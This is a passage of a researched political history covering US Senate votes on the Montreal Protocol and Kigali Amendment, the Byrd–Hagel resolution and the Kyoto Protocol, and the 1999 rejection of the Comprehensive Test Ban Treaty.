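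On 5 June, the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging negotiators to seek a prompt, automatic cut of at least 50% and the virtual elimination of the chemicals. Shultz's department could then warn the rest of the cabinet that a retreat would anger Congress and lead to American controls. The Protocol also required a 50% cut, though more slowly than the resolution had urged. The 83 senators who approved it in March were therefore largely approving what the Senate had requested.

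### The cost-benefit analysis of May 1987

The Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, at first doubted that regulating CFCs was wise. On 15 May 1987 Thomas Moore, one of its three members, sent the Domestic Policy Council *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987), which estimated what the proposed cuts would cost and save. Moore used EPA's projections of skin cancer deaths, with and without controls, among Americans then alive or born through 2075. He put a standard money value on each death avoided and discounted future deaths.

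| Step | US skin cancer deaths avoided | Value in 1987 dollars | Comparison with cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and 20% cut | 992,900 | $1,328 billion | At most $13 billion, so about 100 to 1 |
| Further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion | Apparently justified, but with a much smaller ratio |

The benefits work out to about $1.3 million for each death avoided. Moore took his cost ceiling from the higher of EPA's estimates. Industry had put the cost of a freeze alone at about $1 billion by 2000. Moore described his benefit estimate as a lower bound because it left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and everything unrelated to health. But it could also have been too high, because he assumed that people would not change their behaviour, for instance by staying out of the sun, and relied on models of ozone loss that Hodel's allies disputed. Even if the controls had prevented only a tenth of the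 deaths he estimated, the first step would still have been worth about ten times its cost.

The analysis was less useful for deciding on the second cut, which the cabinet was arguing about. More than 90% of the benefit came from the freeze and the first cut of 20%, which most agencies already accepted. Moore found the further 30% cut justified "on the basis of current knowledge", but added that estimates of its cost would improve with experience and that a review would take place before the cut.

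Stephen DeCanio (2003) concludes in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* that economic arguments played a significant role in the administration's decision. He adds that officials recognised they could not avoid ethical questions about how to value risks and the interests of future generations. Many of the people in Moore's calculation were not yet born, so the result depended partly on how steeply he discounted their deaths.

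It is unclear how much the figures influenced Reagan. On 18 June, before meeting the council, he wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that EPA and the State Department supported, including the automatic second cut. The National Security Archive thinks the cost-benefit analysis must have played a major role, but calls what happened in those six days something of a mystery. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz's personal interventions. Some scholars point out that surgeons had removed skin cancers from Reagan in 1985 and 1987. The White House did not publicise the decision, and Hodel's side lost without a public fight that might have drawn in sympathetic senators.

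### Power to make the cuts without a new law

The Montreal Protocol needed no implementing legislation, so the House of Representatives had no bill to block. Section 157 of the Clean Air Act already allowed EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger public health or welfare. EPA did not have to prove that the harm had occurred. In their papers for the Senate, Sofaer and Negroponte concluded that this power was broad enough to carry out the whole treaty, including its trade restrictions.

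EPA proposed its domestic rule on 14 December 1987, a week before Reagan submitted the treaty to the Senate, according to the agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988). The agency planned to finish the rule by 1 August 1988 and to tie its start to the treaty's entry into force.

Defeating the treaty would have left section 157 in place, along with the pressure from the courts and the bills for deeper cuts. A senator who voted against the treaty to protect American companies from CFC controls would probably have exposed them to controls that their foreign competitors escaped. Congress did not write the Protocol's limits into statute until 1990, when it added Title VI to the Clean Air Act, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

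### Rules against countries that stayed out

The treaty's Article 4 restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From the fourth year they also had to ban imports of listed products that contained the chemicals, and within five years they had to consider restricting products made with them. Members also could not make new agreements to help finance production of the chemicals in non-members.

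These rules prevented factories in non-member countries from taking American producers' customers at home while those producers cut back. They also made staying out of the treaty costly, because exporters in non-member countries would gradually lose their markets in member countries.

That second threat was weaker for the United States than for most countries, because the treaty could hardly take effect without it. The treaty needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The United States consumed about 30%, so if it stayed out, countries accounting for nearly all of the remaining 70% would have had to join. Senators could therefore have stopped the treaty for everyone, at least for a time. But American consent would also matter a great deal abroad, as Reagan argued in his message to the Senate.

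The Protocol had terms that a hostile senator could have attacked. Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years before the controls applied to them. Another clause let the Soviet Union include factories from its five-year plan in the baseline for its cuts. The committee's resolution contained no reservation about either concession, and no senator voted against the treaty.

### What did scientists know on the day of the vote?

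A report in *Nature* in May 1985 revealed a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, but scientists had not all agreed on its cause when Reagan made his decision in June 1987. Shultz wrote that certainty was probably unattainable and that he relied on the growing international agreement about the threat. The negotiators also finished their work without certainty.

The evidence improved between the signing and the vote. An Antarctic expedition that ended in October 1987 found that chlorine chemicals were the primary cause of the ozone loss, and a scientific conference confirmed this in November, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone problem. Some American lawmakers called that month for new talks to strengthen the Protocol. In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont, a leading producer, to stop making CFCs, and its chairman refused in early March. By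 then the debate in Congress had shifted to whether the treaty did enough.

The finding that changed policy most came just after the vote. Later in March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, announced that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, which showed that the loss was not confined to Antarctica. DuPont, which had refused to phase out CFCs only weeks earlier, announced that it would do so. On the day he ratified the treaty, Reagan referred to data from "the last few weeks", and EPA head Lee Thomas spoke of "recent disturbing scientific evidence" in EPA's *Lee M. Thomas Statement on U.S. Ratification of the Montreal Protocol* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September Thomas, citing the panel, said for the first time that countries had to go beyond the Protocol.

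The panel's announcement therefore cannot explain the 83 votes. Some senators may have heard of the results in advance, but the Senate had already asked for a 50% cut the previous June. Scientific evidence mattered earlier, as the source of the risk estimates behind EPA's position and Moore's figures.

The United States later ended almost all CFC production, by 1996. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a critical study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, put the cost for refrigeration and air conditioning alone at $44.5 to $99.4 billion over a decade. The study does not show that Moore was wrong, because it covers a much faster and deeper cut than he had considered, but it does show that senators in 1988 were voting on the cheaper part of what followed.

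### The Kigali vote of 2022

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, amended the Protocol to reduce HFCs. A group of Republicans asked Donald Trump to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate during his first term, but he did not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022). Joe Biden submitted it in 2021.

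By then, Congress had already ordered the cuts in the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, passed in December 2020 as part of a large spending law. The act requires EPA to reduce HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036. EPA found that the act and the amendment covered nearly the same chemicals on the same schedule. The act's lead sponsor was John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where two companies made HFCs. In *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (2022), Shelley Moore Capito, the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee, gave the act as her reason for supporting the amendment. She told colleagues that ratification would give EPA no new powers.

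The amendment also had business support. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette listed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers among its backers, alongside NRDC. The trade association for air conditioning makers claimed that American manufacturers supplied 75% of the world's equipment and would export more. In May 2022 the Foreign Relations Committee sent the amendment to the full Senate without opposition.

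Opposition then grew among Republicans, mainly over China. The amendment treats China as a developing country, which John Barrasso of Wyoming said put the United States at a disadvantage "for 10 additional years" (Wolfson, *Barrasso Scores Victory With Amendment That Prevents China From Receiving Preferential Status*, 2022). Barrasso had chaired the environment committee when it managed the 2020 act. Americans for Prosperity objected more broadly, calling the restrictions a tax on consumers and a surrender of sovereignty to the United Nations (*AFP Statement on the Passage of the Kigali Amendment*, 2022). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate Ratifies Anti-Consumer Kigali Amendment* added that a treaty would be harder to reverse than a statute if consumers objected to the cost.

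On 21 September 2022, the Senate voted 96 to 0 to add a declaration and a condition to the resolution of ratification, both proposed by Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Dan Sullivan of Alaska. The declaration said that China is not a developing country, and the condition required the Secretary of State to propose that the Protocol's members remove China from their list of developing countries. This only obliged the United States to make a proposal, which other governments could reject, although some reports said it ended China's special treatment.

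The Senate then approved the amendment by 69 to 27. Approval required 64 of the 96 votes cast, so the amendment would have failed if six supporters had switched sides. All 27 opponents were Republicans who had just voted for the wording on China. They may have thought a proposal was worth little while China kept its extra ten years, or they may have had other reasons. The 21 Republicans who voted in favour included the party's leader, Mitch McConnell. His deputy, John Thune, who has led the Senate majority since 2025, voted against.

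The Senate can therefore still approve a treaty of this kind, but another unanimous vote like the one in 1988 looks unlikely. Conditions were at least as good in 2022, when a law already required almost identical cuts and the main industry wanted the treaty for its exports, yet more than half of the Republicans who voted opposed it. The 1987 text had also given developing countries extra time, but by 2022 China was a major industrial competitor, and governments in climate talks had been divided for decades over what developing countries should have to do. The domestic law probably helped the treaty reach two-thirds, as Capito's statement suggests, though Barrasso's vote shows that a senator could accept the regulation at home and reject the international commitment.

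### Where the United States stands now

The United States remains a party to both the Protocol and the Kigali Amendment. *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the amendment's members. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, and allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) does not include the United States among the 22 that had not.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the United Nations climate convention. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not list the Montreal Protocol or its parent agreement, the Vienna Convention, but it states that Trump's review of further findings is continuing.

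EPA has relaxed some domestic rules. In May 2026 it gave supermarkets, cold stores and other users more time to move away from HFCs, and opponents challenged the change in a federal appeals court in July. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Extends Compliance Deadlines and Weakens Coverage for HFC Regulations* explains that the 2020 act gives EPA separate powers over the production of HFCs, their handling, and their use in particular products. The May rule revises the restrictions on use but does not repeal the 85% cut in production and consumption, which the act itself requires. EPA (2026) acknowledges that it must meet its duties under the act "unless and until Congress amends federal law".

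## What did the 95–0 Byrd–Hagel vote do to the Kyoto Protocol?

The Senate approved its first climate treaty even faster than it had approved the Montreal Protocol. President George H. W. Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro on 12 June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The Foreign Relations Committee reported it favourably on 1 October, according to the U.S. Senate's calendar, and senators consented on 7 October. They voted by division, in which senators stand to be counted and nobody records their names. Six days later, Bush (1992) announced in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify.

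The convention was easy to approve because it did not oblige any country to cut its emissions by a set amount. Developed countries had only a voluntary aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Two Republicans praised this feature in the Congressional Record's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992). Trent Lott of Mississippi said Bush had been wise to refuse targets and timetables. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, a coal state, had worried that a later administration might interpret the convention as binding, and he saw no sign that developing countries would accept similar limits. The committee's chair, Claiborne Pell, a Rhode Island Democrat, assured him that any move to binding targets would come back to the Senate for approval, and the committee repeated this assurance in its report. Pell wanted governments to start negotiating targets at once.

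### The exemption agreed in Berlin

By 1995 most developed countries were on course to miss the voluntary aim. Governments met in Berlin that spring and agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for developed countries by the end of 1997. Under this agreement, which became known as the Berlin Mandate, the talks would bring no new commitments for developing countries, as India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) summarises.

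The convention's Annex I listed the developed countries, mainly the wealthy democracies, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The other 129 members counted as developing countries, including China, India and Brazil but also South Korea and Mexico. Their governments argued that the developed countries were historically responsible for climate change and could better afford to act, according to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*. They said their own priority was to end poverty.

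In July 1996 Timothy Wirth, an under secretary of state and former senator, announced that the United States wanted the new targets to be legally binding. Bill Clinton's administration had not asked the Senate to approve this change or the Berlin Mandate. American companies had been lobbying against fixed targets since the Berlin meeting, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Berlin Mandate*. In November 1996, eighteen farm and food groups asked Clinton to withdraw his support for binding limits until more scientists agreed that the limits were justified. Their letter appears in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997).

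### Senate Resolution 98, clause by clause

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced the resolution on 12 June 1997 with Chuck Hagel, Nebraska Republican. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 98* (1997) lists 46 sponsors that day. By the time of the vote there were 65, made up of 45 Republicans and 20 Democrats, whose names appear on the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997). The text has four parts that matter here:

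- The United States should not sign an agreement that sets new limits for Annex I countries unless it also sets "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". These could be commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, so a developing country might comply by slowing the growth of its emissions.
- The United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm its economy. The senators did not define serious harm or name anyone to judge it.
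- If the president submits an agreement to the Senate, it should come with an explanation of the laws and regulations needed to carry it out, and a detailed analysis of its costs.
- The Senate's two party leaders should appoint a bipartisan group of senators to follow the talks and report back. Byrd's June text did not include this idea, and the final version mentions it only in the preamble, as "desirable".

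The resolution said the United States should sign an agreement only if it met both conditions. Signing does not require a Senate vote, but Byrd and Hagel said they wanted to revive the "advice" half of "advice and consent."

### What senators thought they were voting for

On 25 July senators debated the resolution for two hours, and none of them spoke against it. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, controlled the hour that would normally have gone to opponents, but he too planned to vote for it. Pat Roberts of Kansas complained that he had only two minutes to speak on a question affecting everyone in America because his colleagues wanted to catch their planes.

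Byrd accepted that climate change was a real risk. He said that droughts, floods and storms seemed worse than when he was younger, and that the evidence justified acting immediately. He objected to the exemption agreed in Berlin, which he called a "fundamental blunder". He said that by 2015 China would burn 42% of the world's coal and the United States 16%. In his view, developing countries could start modestly and do more later, but they had to accept binding commitments at Kyoto, where negotiators would meet in December. He believed the resolution would strengthen the American negotiators. If they exempted developing countries, he warned, "count me in on the assassination of the treaty".

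Hagel thought scientists had not shown that there was a problem to solve, and he was sure the treaty under negotiation would fail both conditions. James Inhofe of Oklahoma said he would vote against the treaty whatever happened to the resolution. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had not sponsored the resolution, thought it too weak because it implied that the United States might accept binding limits on some terms. Kyl pointed out that his colleagues already disagreed about the first condition. Some thought it required developing countries to accept the same cuts by the same dates. Others thought it required only the same timetable, which Kyl said would allow those countries very easy targets.

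Several senators who wanted a treaty read the condition loosely. Kerry said a poor country could take two, three, five or more extra years to reach its goal if it was making an honest effort. Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, thought developed countries could start cutting emissions first, as long as developing countries accepted numerical targets before the period ended. Patty Murray of Washington said she supported a negotiated treaty and thanked Byrd for improving the American bargaining position. Max Baucus of Montana said even the administration could accept the resolution, and recalled Wirth describing it as "largely on the button".

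Byrd made it easier for these senators to vote yes by answering prearranged questions on the floor. He assured Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, and John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, that he was not asking for identical commitments. Bingaman had refused to sponsor the resolution because he feared it would hold the poorest countries to American standards. Byrd also told Kerry that negotiators might explore emissions trading, in which a country that cuts more than required can sell the surplus to another. Kerry then dropped an amendment he had prepared. But Byrd spoke only for himself, and Hagel had already told the Senate that he opposed emissions trading in any form.

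Near the end Kerry said that nothing in the resolution was inconsistent with the Berlin Mandate. Byrd replied that it was inconsistent and that he had meant it to be. Kerry asked for another minute and corrected himself.

The senators disagreed just as openly about the science, but this did not affect how they voted. Lott, by then the majority leader, said scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, while Kerry said it was already happening. Both voted yes, and Kerry explained that the resolution was about "how we will approach the question of reducing greenhouse gases, not whether".

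Fear of losing jobs to exempt countries brought them closer together. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, estimated that the treaty would cost 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs, and manufacturers and farmers also opposed it. A study by Argonne National Laboratory for the Energy Department found that limiting emissions only in developed countries could push heavy industry abroad without reducing world emissions. Byrd called the study's worst case "worrisome". Barbara Mikulski, a Maryland Democrat who supported international action on the environment, said jobs were her one compelling reason for backing the resolution.

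The administration had no estimate of its own to set against the industry and union forecasts that senators could cite. The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated the cost of the CFC cuts in 1987 but could not do the same for climate. According to Hagel, its chair, Janet Yellen, told a House committee that the administration's climate study had failed and that trying to estimate the effects of binding limits would be futile.

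### From the resolution to the Kyoto text

Clinton's public position moved towards the resolution, but his negotiators did not make its first condition a requirement. According to Hagel in the Congressional Record (1997) for 3 October, Wirth told the new Senate observer group that week that an agreement at Kyoto was very unlikely to include developing countries. On 22 October Clinton proposed binding targets for developed countries and called for "meaningful participation" by developing ones.

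Some senators said this met the resolution. The next day, Hagel advised them to reread the resolution, since it was only five pages long (Congressional Record, 1997). He quoted Mark Hambley, the American negotiator then in Bonn, who had said that the proposal "imposes no new substantive commitments on developing countries now" and was fully consistent with the Berlin Mandate, which Byrd had set out to overturn.

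Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. It would require the United States to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7% below 1990 levels. The administration put the real cut at about 3% because of changes in how countries would count some gases and forests. Byrd said American emissions in those years would still have to be more than 30% lower than they would otherwise have been.

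| What senators had asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| Binding commitments from developing countries in the same period | None, and China refused outright |
| No serious harm to the economy | No clear answer, because the administration had published no full analysis by January 1998 |
| An explanation of the laws needed and the costs | Due only when a president submitted the protocol, which none has done |
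| A Senate observer group | A group chaired by Hagel, with six senators on the delegation at Kyoto |

In a speech on 29 January 1998, Byrd said the protocol met neither condition, although his complaint about the economy was mainly that nobody had shown what the protocol would cost (Congressional Record, 1998). He said it had "virtually no chance" of winning two-thirds of the Senate, and that Clinton agreed.

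Byrd also praised the negotiators for winning several provisions that might have helped gain senators' support, though these did not make up for the lack of commitments from developing countries. Countries could trade emissions and earn credit for projects in the developing world, and the first targets came due later than the European Union had wanted. At the Pentagon's insistence, the negotiators had also obtained an exemption for emissions from multilateral military operations under the United Nations. A Washington Post article that Byrd put into the record suggested that Clinton's officials may have wanted to deprive Republicans of an argument about national security.

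Byrd had asked Clinton in a letter of 16 December not to sign yet, and he repeated the request in his speech, because he feared a signature would persuade developing countries that they could hold out. An American diplomat signed for Clinton anyway on 12 November 1998, during the next round of talks in Buenos Aires. This went against the resolution, but senators could do nothing about the signature itself. Clinton said he would not submit the protocol until important developing countries agreed to participate meaningfully, and he left office in January 2001 without submitting it.

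### How the House joined in

The House could still vote on funding to carry out the protocol. In 1998 Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, promoted a spending-bill provision, or rider, that barred the Environmental Protection Agency from proposing or issuing rules to implement Kyoto before the Senate approved it. Clinton signed the bill that October, three weeks before the United States signed the protocol. Congress repeated the restriction in the next two years.

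A rider of this kind lets opponents obstruct a treaty without a two-thirds majority, or even a simple majority, against it. They need only enough votes to put the condition into a bill that funds whole departments. The president then has to accept the condition or refuse the entire bill. The rider's weakness is that it normally lasts for one year, so opponents have to win again every year.

The riders probably changed little in practice, because the administration said it did not plan to implement the protocol without the Senate's consent. In April 1998, however, EPA's general counsel had alarmed Kyoto's opponents by concluding that the Clean Air Act, the law behind the CFC cuts, also covered carbon dioxide. The riders prevented the agency from using that power to put the protocol into effect without the Senate.

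House leaders could also threaten other parts of Clinton's programme. Tom DeLay, the Republican whip, warned that supporting Kyoto would make it harder for Clinton to renew "fast-track", a procedure for quick votes on trade agreements. LLRX's *The Kyoto Protocol*, a column on a legal research website, reported the warning in early 1998. The column also said the protocol would need implementing legislation after Senate approval, so the House would have had another chance to stop it.

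### Bush's letter of 2001

On 13 March 2001 the new president, George W. Bush, wrote to Hagel and three other Republican senators that he opposed the protocol because it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had raised the same two objections. Bush also cited the 95–0 vote as evidence of a clear consensus against Kyoto, although senators had voted more than four months before negotiators finished the text. He neither submitted the protocol to the Senate nor withdrew the American signature.

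Other governments went ahead without the United States. To take effect, the protocol needed at least 55 members, including developed countries responsible for 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36%, so the others could reach the threshold only if Russia, with about 17%, joined them. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. American opposition therefore delayed the protocol and left out the largest emitter among the developed countries, but did not stop it.

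### Did the resolution keep the United States out?

Ben Lieberman (2009), in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, claims that the United States never ratified Kyoto because the protocol violated the resolution. He wrote this for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted Barack Obama to observe the same conditions. The claim has some support, because Clinton's test for submitting the protocol resembled the first condition and Bush repeated both conditions when he rejected it. The vote also put 95 senators on record, and any who later supported Kyoto would have had to explain why.

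But Lieberman goes too far in calling the non-binding resolution "still U.S. policy" in 2009. Clinton signed Kyoto despite it, and Obama joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote.

The resolution may instead have recorded opposition that already existed. McConnell had made the main argument against Kyoto in October 1992, when he said that binding targets for the United States would hurt its economy and that developing countries would not match them. The farm groups wrote to Clinton seven months before Byrd and Hagel introduced the resolution. 46 senators had sponsored it a week before Hagel held his first hearing on the negotiations, so the hearings cannot explain their position.

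The choice between these explanations depends on whether Kyoto could have won 67 votes without the resolution, which looks very unlikely. Republicans held 55 seats, so even if all 45 Democrats had voted for the protocol, it would have needed 22 Republicans. Byrd, Mikulski and Wendell Ford of Kentucky, all Democrats, had objected strongly to exempting developing countries. Defeating the protocol would have taken only 34 votes, and 45 Republicans had sponsored a resolution against signing an agreement of this kind, so eleven of them could have changed their minds and the remaining 34 could still have defeated it.

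The wording of the resolution made little difference to this count. Kerry and Lieberman of Connecticut had read the first condition as generously as anyone, but both still expected developing countries to accept some binding commitments, and Kyoto gave those countries no new ones. Senators who read the condition strictly could therefore agree with those who read it loosely that the treaty fell short. Their disagreement would have mattered if China and India had accepted weak or late targets. Byrd might then have supported the treaty, while Inhofe had already said that he would not.

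The resolution probably had a smaller effect than Lieberman of the Heritage Foundation claims. Still, Clinton learned from it before the final talks which concession senators most wanted, and Bush gained a bipartisan vote to cite. It may also have discouraged Clinton from submitting the protocol to test senators' opinions, though no record shows that he had enough votes to make the attempt worthwhile.

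The tally is a poor measure of how many senators opposed Kyoto. Senators risked very little by voting yes on a non-binding text, especially after Byrd had offered a mild interpretation to those who wanted one. Thirty-three of the 95 votes came from senators who had not sponsored the resolution, including Kyl, who found it too weak, and Kerry and Bingaman, who had worried that it was too strong. A senator could also believe that Clinton should demand more from China and still prefer Kyoto to no treaty.

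A later vote gives a better idea of how divided the Senate was. In October 2003 it considered a bill by John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joseph Lieberman to limit American greenhouse gas emissions without waiting for developing countries to do the same. Both men had voted for Byrd–Hagel. The bill failed by 43 to 55. The two votes are not directly comparable, because the bill was domestic legislation with weaker targets than Kyoto's and some seats had changed hands since 1997. Still, 43 senators were willing to accept binding limits at home, and the 55 who voted against the bill would have been far more than enough to defeat a treaty.

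## Why did the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty fail?

Bill Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997, but he never submitted the Kyoto Protocol, and this helped opponents of the test ban delay it. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wrote that he would hold no hearings on the test ban until Clinton submitted Kyoto and some agreements on missile defence. The treaty stayed in committee for almost two years. Then the Republican leaders suddenly offered a vote, and two weeks later the Senate rejected the treaty by 48 to 51.

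### From a limited ban to a total one

The 1963 treaty had left governments free to test underground. The central promise of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with no end date (Scheinman, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*). A worldwide network of 321 stations would pick up signs of explosions, and members could ask for inspectors to visit a suspicious site. The treaty could take effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors had all ratified it. By October 1999, 26 had done so.

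The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress imposed a pause that Clinton later extended, so the treaty would not have stopped any planned tests. It would have turned a policy that a later president could reverse into a permanent international obligation.

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for vigorous underground testing in return for their support. Clinton could not offer that under a comprehensive ban, so he offered the weapons laboratories stockpile stewardship instead. In this programme, which cost about $4.5 billion a year, scientists would check the warheads with computer simulations, laser experiments and tests of separate parts.

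Clinton also promised six safeguards, including Safeguard F in case stewardship did not work. It said the president would "be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of weapon they considered critical (Congressional Record, 13 October 1999). Democrats wrote the safeguards into the resolution of ratification as conditions, with wording that required the president to withdraw if testing became necessary. Unlike Kennedy's letter, these conditions would have bound later presidents.

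### Helms's price

Clinton's officials hoped to meet half of Helms's demand. They planned to submit the missile defence agreements, which updated a 1972 treaty with Moscow, once Russia had ratified the START II nuclear arms treaty, but the Russian parliament did not do so in time. The other half, submitting the Kyoto Protocol, was even harder because the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it.

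*Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate* (Kimball, 1998) reported that Trent Lott, the majority leader, fully supported Helms's refusal. Democrats could not force the treaty out of committee, because Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats.

The administration did not press very hard either. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, called the treaty one of Clinton's top priorities in January 1998, but his staff were busy winning approval for NATO's expansion. Clinton's impeachment and the war over Kosovo took up much of the following year. The Arms Control Association, which had campaigned for the ban, criticizes him in *What Went Wrong* for never putting a senior official in charge of finding votes for the treaty.

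### Kyl counts the votes

Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had thought the Byrd–Hagel resolution too weak, organised the opposition. In April 1999 he learned that the administration had arranged an international conference on the treaty for that autumn, and he expected a campaign for ratification to follow. He and Paul Coverdell of Georgia began privately asking other Republicans how they would vote.

The Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, an account based largely on Republican sources, describes how the treaty's opponents worked. They compiled briefing books during the August recess and flew in two retired officials from the Livermore weapons laboratory. On 21 September James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, spoke at a lunch for Republican senators. Lott said later that Schlesinger had influenced him more than anyone else. Susan Collins of Maine, a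 moderate, was wavering until Schlesinger met her alone for half an hour.

Sixteen of the 17 Republican senators facing re-election in 2000 told Kyl and Coverdell that they would be happy to see the treaty defeated in 1999, before it could become a problem in their campaigns.

Terry Deibel, who reconstructed the episode for Foreign Affairs in 2002, gives a slightly lower figure for Kyl's count at the end of September than the Examiner does.

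| Date in 1999 | Senators firmly against | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June | As many as 30 | Washington Examiner |
| 14 September | 34 | Kyl, cited by the Arms Control Association |
| End of September | 42 | Deibel |
| End of September | 44 | Washington Examiner |
| 13 October | 51 | Roll call, Voteview |

Thirty-four votes were enough to block the treaty, but Lott and Helms wanted 40 before they risked a vote. Helms expected some opponents to give way under pressure from the White House, as they had over a chemical weapons treaty in 1997. Both counts for the end of September put the opposition at 40 or more.

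Senate Democrats did not know about this work and were campaigning in public, hoping to embarrass Helms into holding hearings. On 20 July all 45 signed a letter asking for hearings and a vote. In his reply to Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, Helms suggested that Dorgan ask Clinton to submit the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. On 8 September Dorgan threatened to stand on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the test ban treaty moved forward.

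### The Democrats accept a vote

On 22 September Berger and the Democratic leaders agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for hearings and a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Lott might respond by scheduling a vote at short notice, but thought it unlikely. A week later Joseph Biden, the Foreign Relations Committee's senior Democrat, told the Republicans about the plan. Lott answered that no resolution was necessary, because he would gladly schedule 10 hours of debate and a vote by 7 October.

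The Democrats refused those terms and asked for more time. On 1 October they accepted 22 hours of debate, one amendment for each side and a vote as early as 12 October. The agreement required unanimous consent, so when senators later complained about the schedule, James Inhofe of Oklahoma told them that every one of them had endorsed it by not objecting.

The Democrats had several reasons to accept the offer of a vote. After demanding one for two years, they would have looked foolish refusing it. If the Senate did not vote in 1999, it would probably not take up the treaty until the middle of 2001, after the presidential election. Biden said that if the treaty was going to die, the world should at least know who had killed it. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, expected to find Republicans willing to work out revisions. According to Deibel, some Democrats also thought a defeat would be useful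 in the 2000 campaign, but White House aides advised rejecting the offer because two weeks was too short to win over Republicans.

Daschle's hope depended on negotiating conditions, but the agreement allowed the Democrats only one amendment, which they used for the safeguards Clinton had already promised.

### Would old warheads still work?

Kyl set out the opponents' case on 8 October, when the floor debate began (Congressional Record (1999)). He argued that nuclear weapons have thousands of parts, some of them radioactive, and that nobody had much experience of how they age. The designers had expected the weapons to last about 20 years. Laboratories had replaced old designs before age became a problem, but they could not develop new ones without tests. The plutonium cores of some weapons might last 35 years, and many were already about 30 years old.

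Six former secretaries of defence from Republican administrations, including James Schlesinger, Dick Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, argued against the treaty in a letter. They wrote that confidence in American nuclear weapons "would inevitably decline" under the treaty, and that this would make American threats of retaliation less believable.

Kyl's figures came from a 1987 report by the Livermore laboratory, which found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems after deployment. In three-quarters of those cases, scientists had discovered the problem only because they were still testing.

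The treaty's supporters had newer figures that seemed to show the opposite. In 1996 the three weapons laboratories studied about 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1% of them. Staff usually found defects by taking sample weapons apart and inspecting the components. Of 387 tests since 1970, only one had detected a flaw caused by ageing.

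Both sets of figures can be correct, because the 1987 report counted designs and the 1996 study counted individual defects. The 1987 report also included designs that had never worked properly in some conditions. The 1996 study was more relevant to the arsenal of 1999, which consisted of aging, tested designs. But it shows only how scientists discovered defects, and some repairs might still have needed a test to confirm they worked.

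Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons since 1950, testified that technicians could rebuild a part to its original specification any number of times, and it would be as good as new each time. John Nuckolls, a former Livermore director, had warned Kyl in September that exact copies might be impossible because materials and manufacturing methods had changed and the people who made the original parts were leaving. The stewardship programme was supposed to help with such uncertainties, but it would not have all its tools until about 2010, and the large laser central to the programme was already late and over budget.

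Biden thought Kyl was asking for more certainty than deterrence required. The United States had about 6,000 sophisticated warheads, and he argued that no enemy would attack just because it suspected that 1,000 or even 3,000 of them might fail. He also asked why allies who relied on these weapons for protection had signed the treaty and wanted the Senate to approve it. That morning, the leaders of Britain, France and Germany had urged approval in The New York Times.

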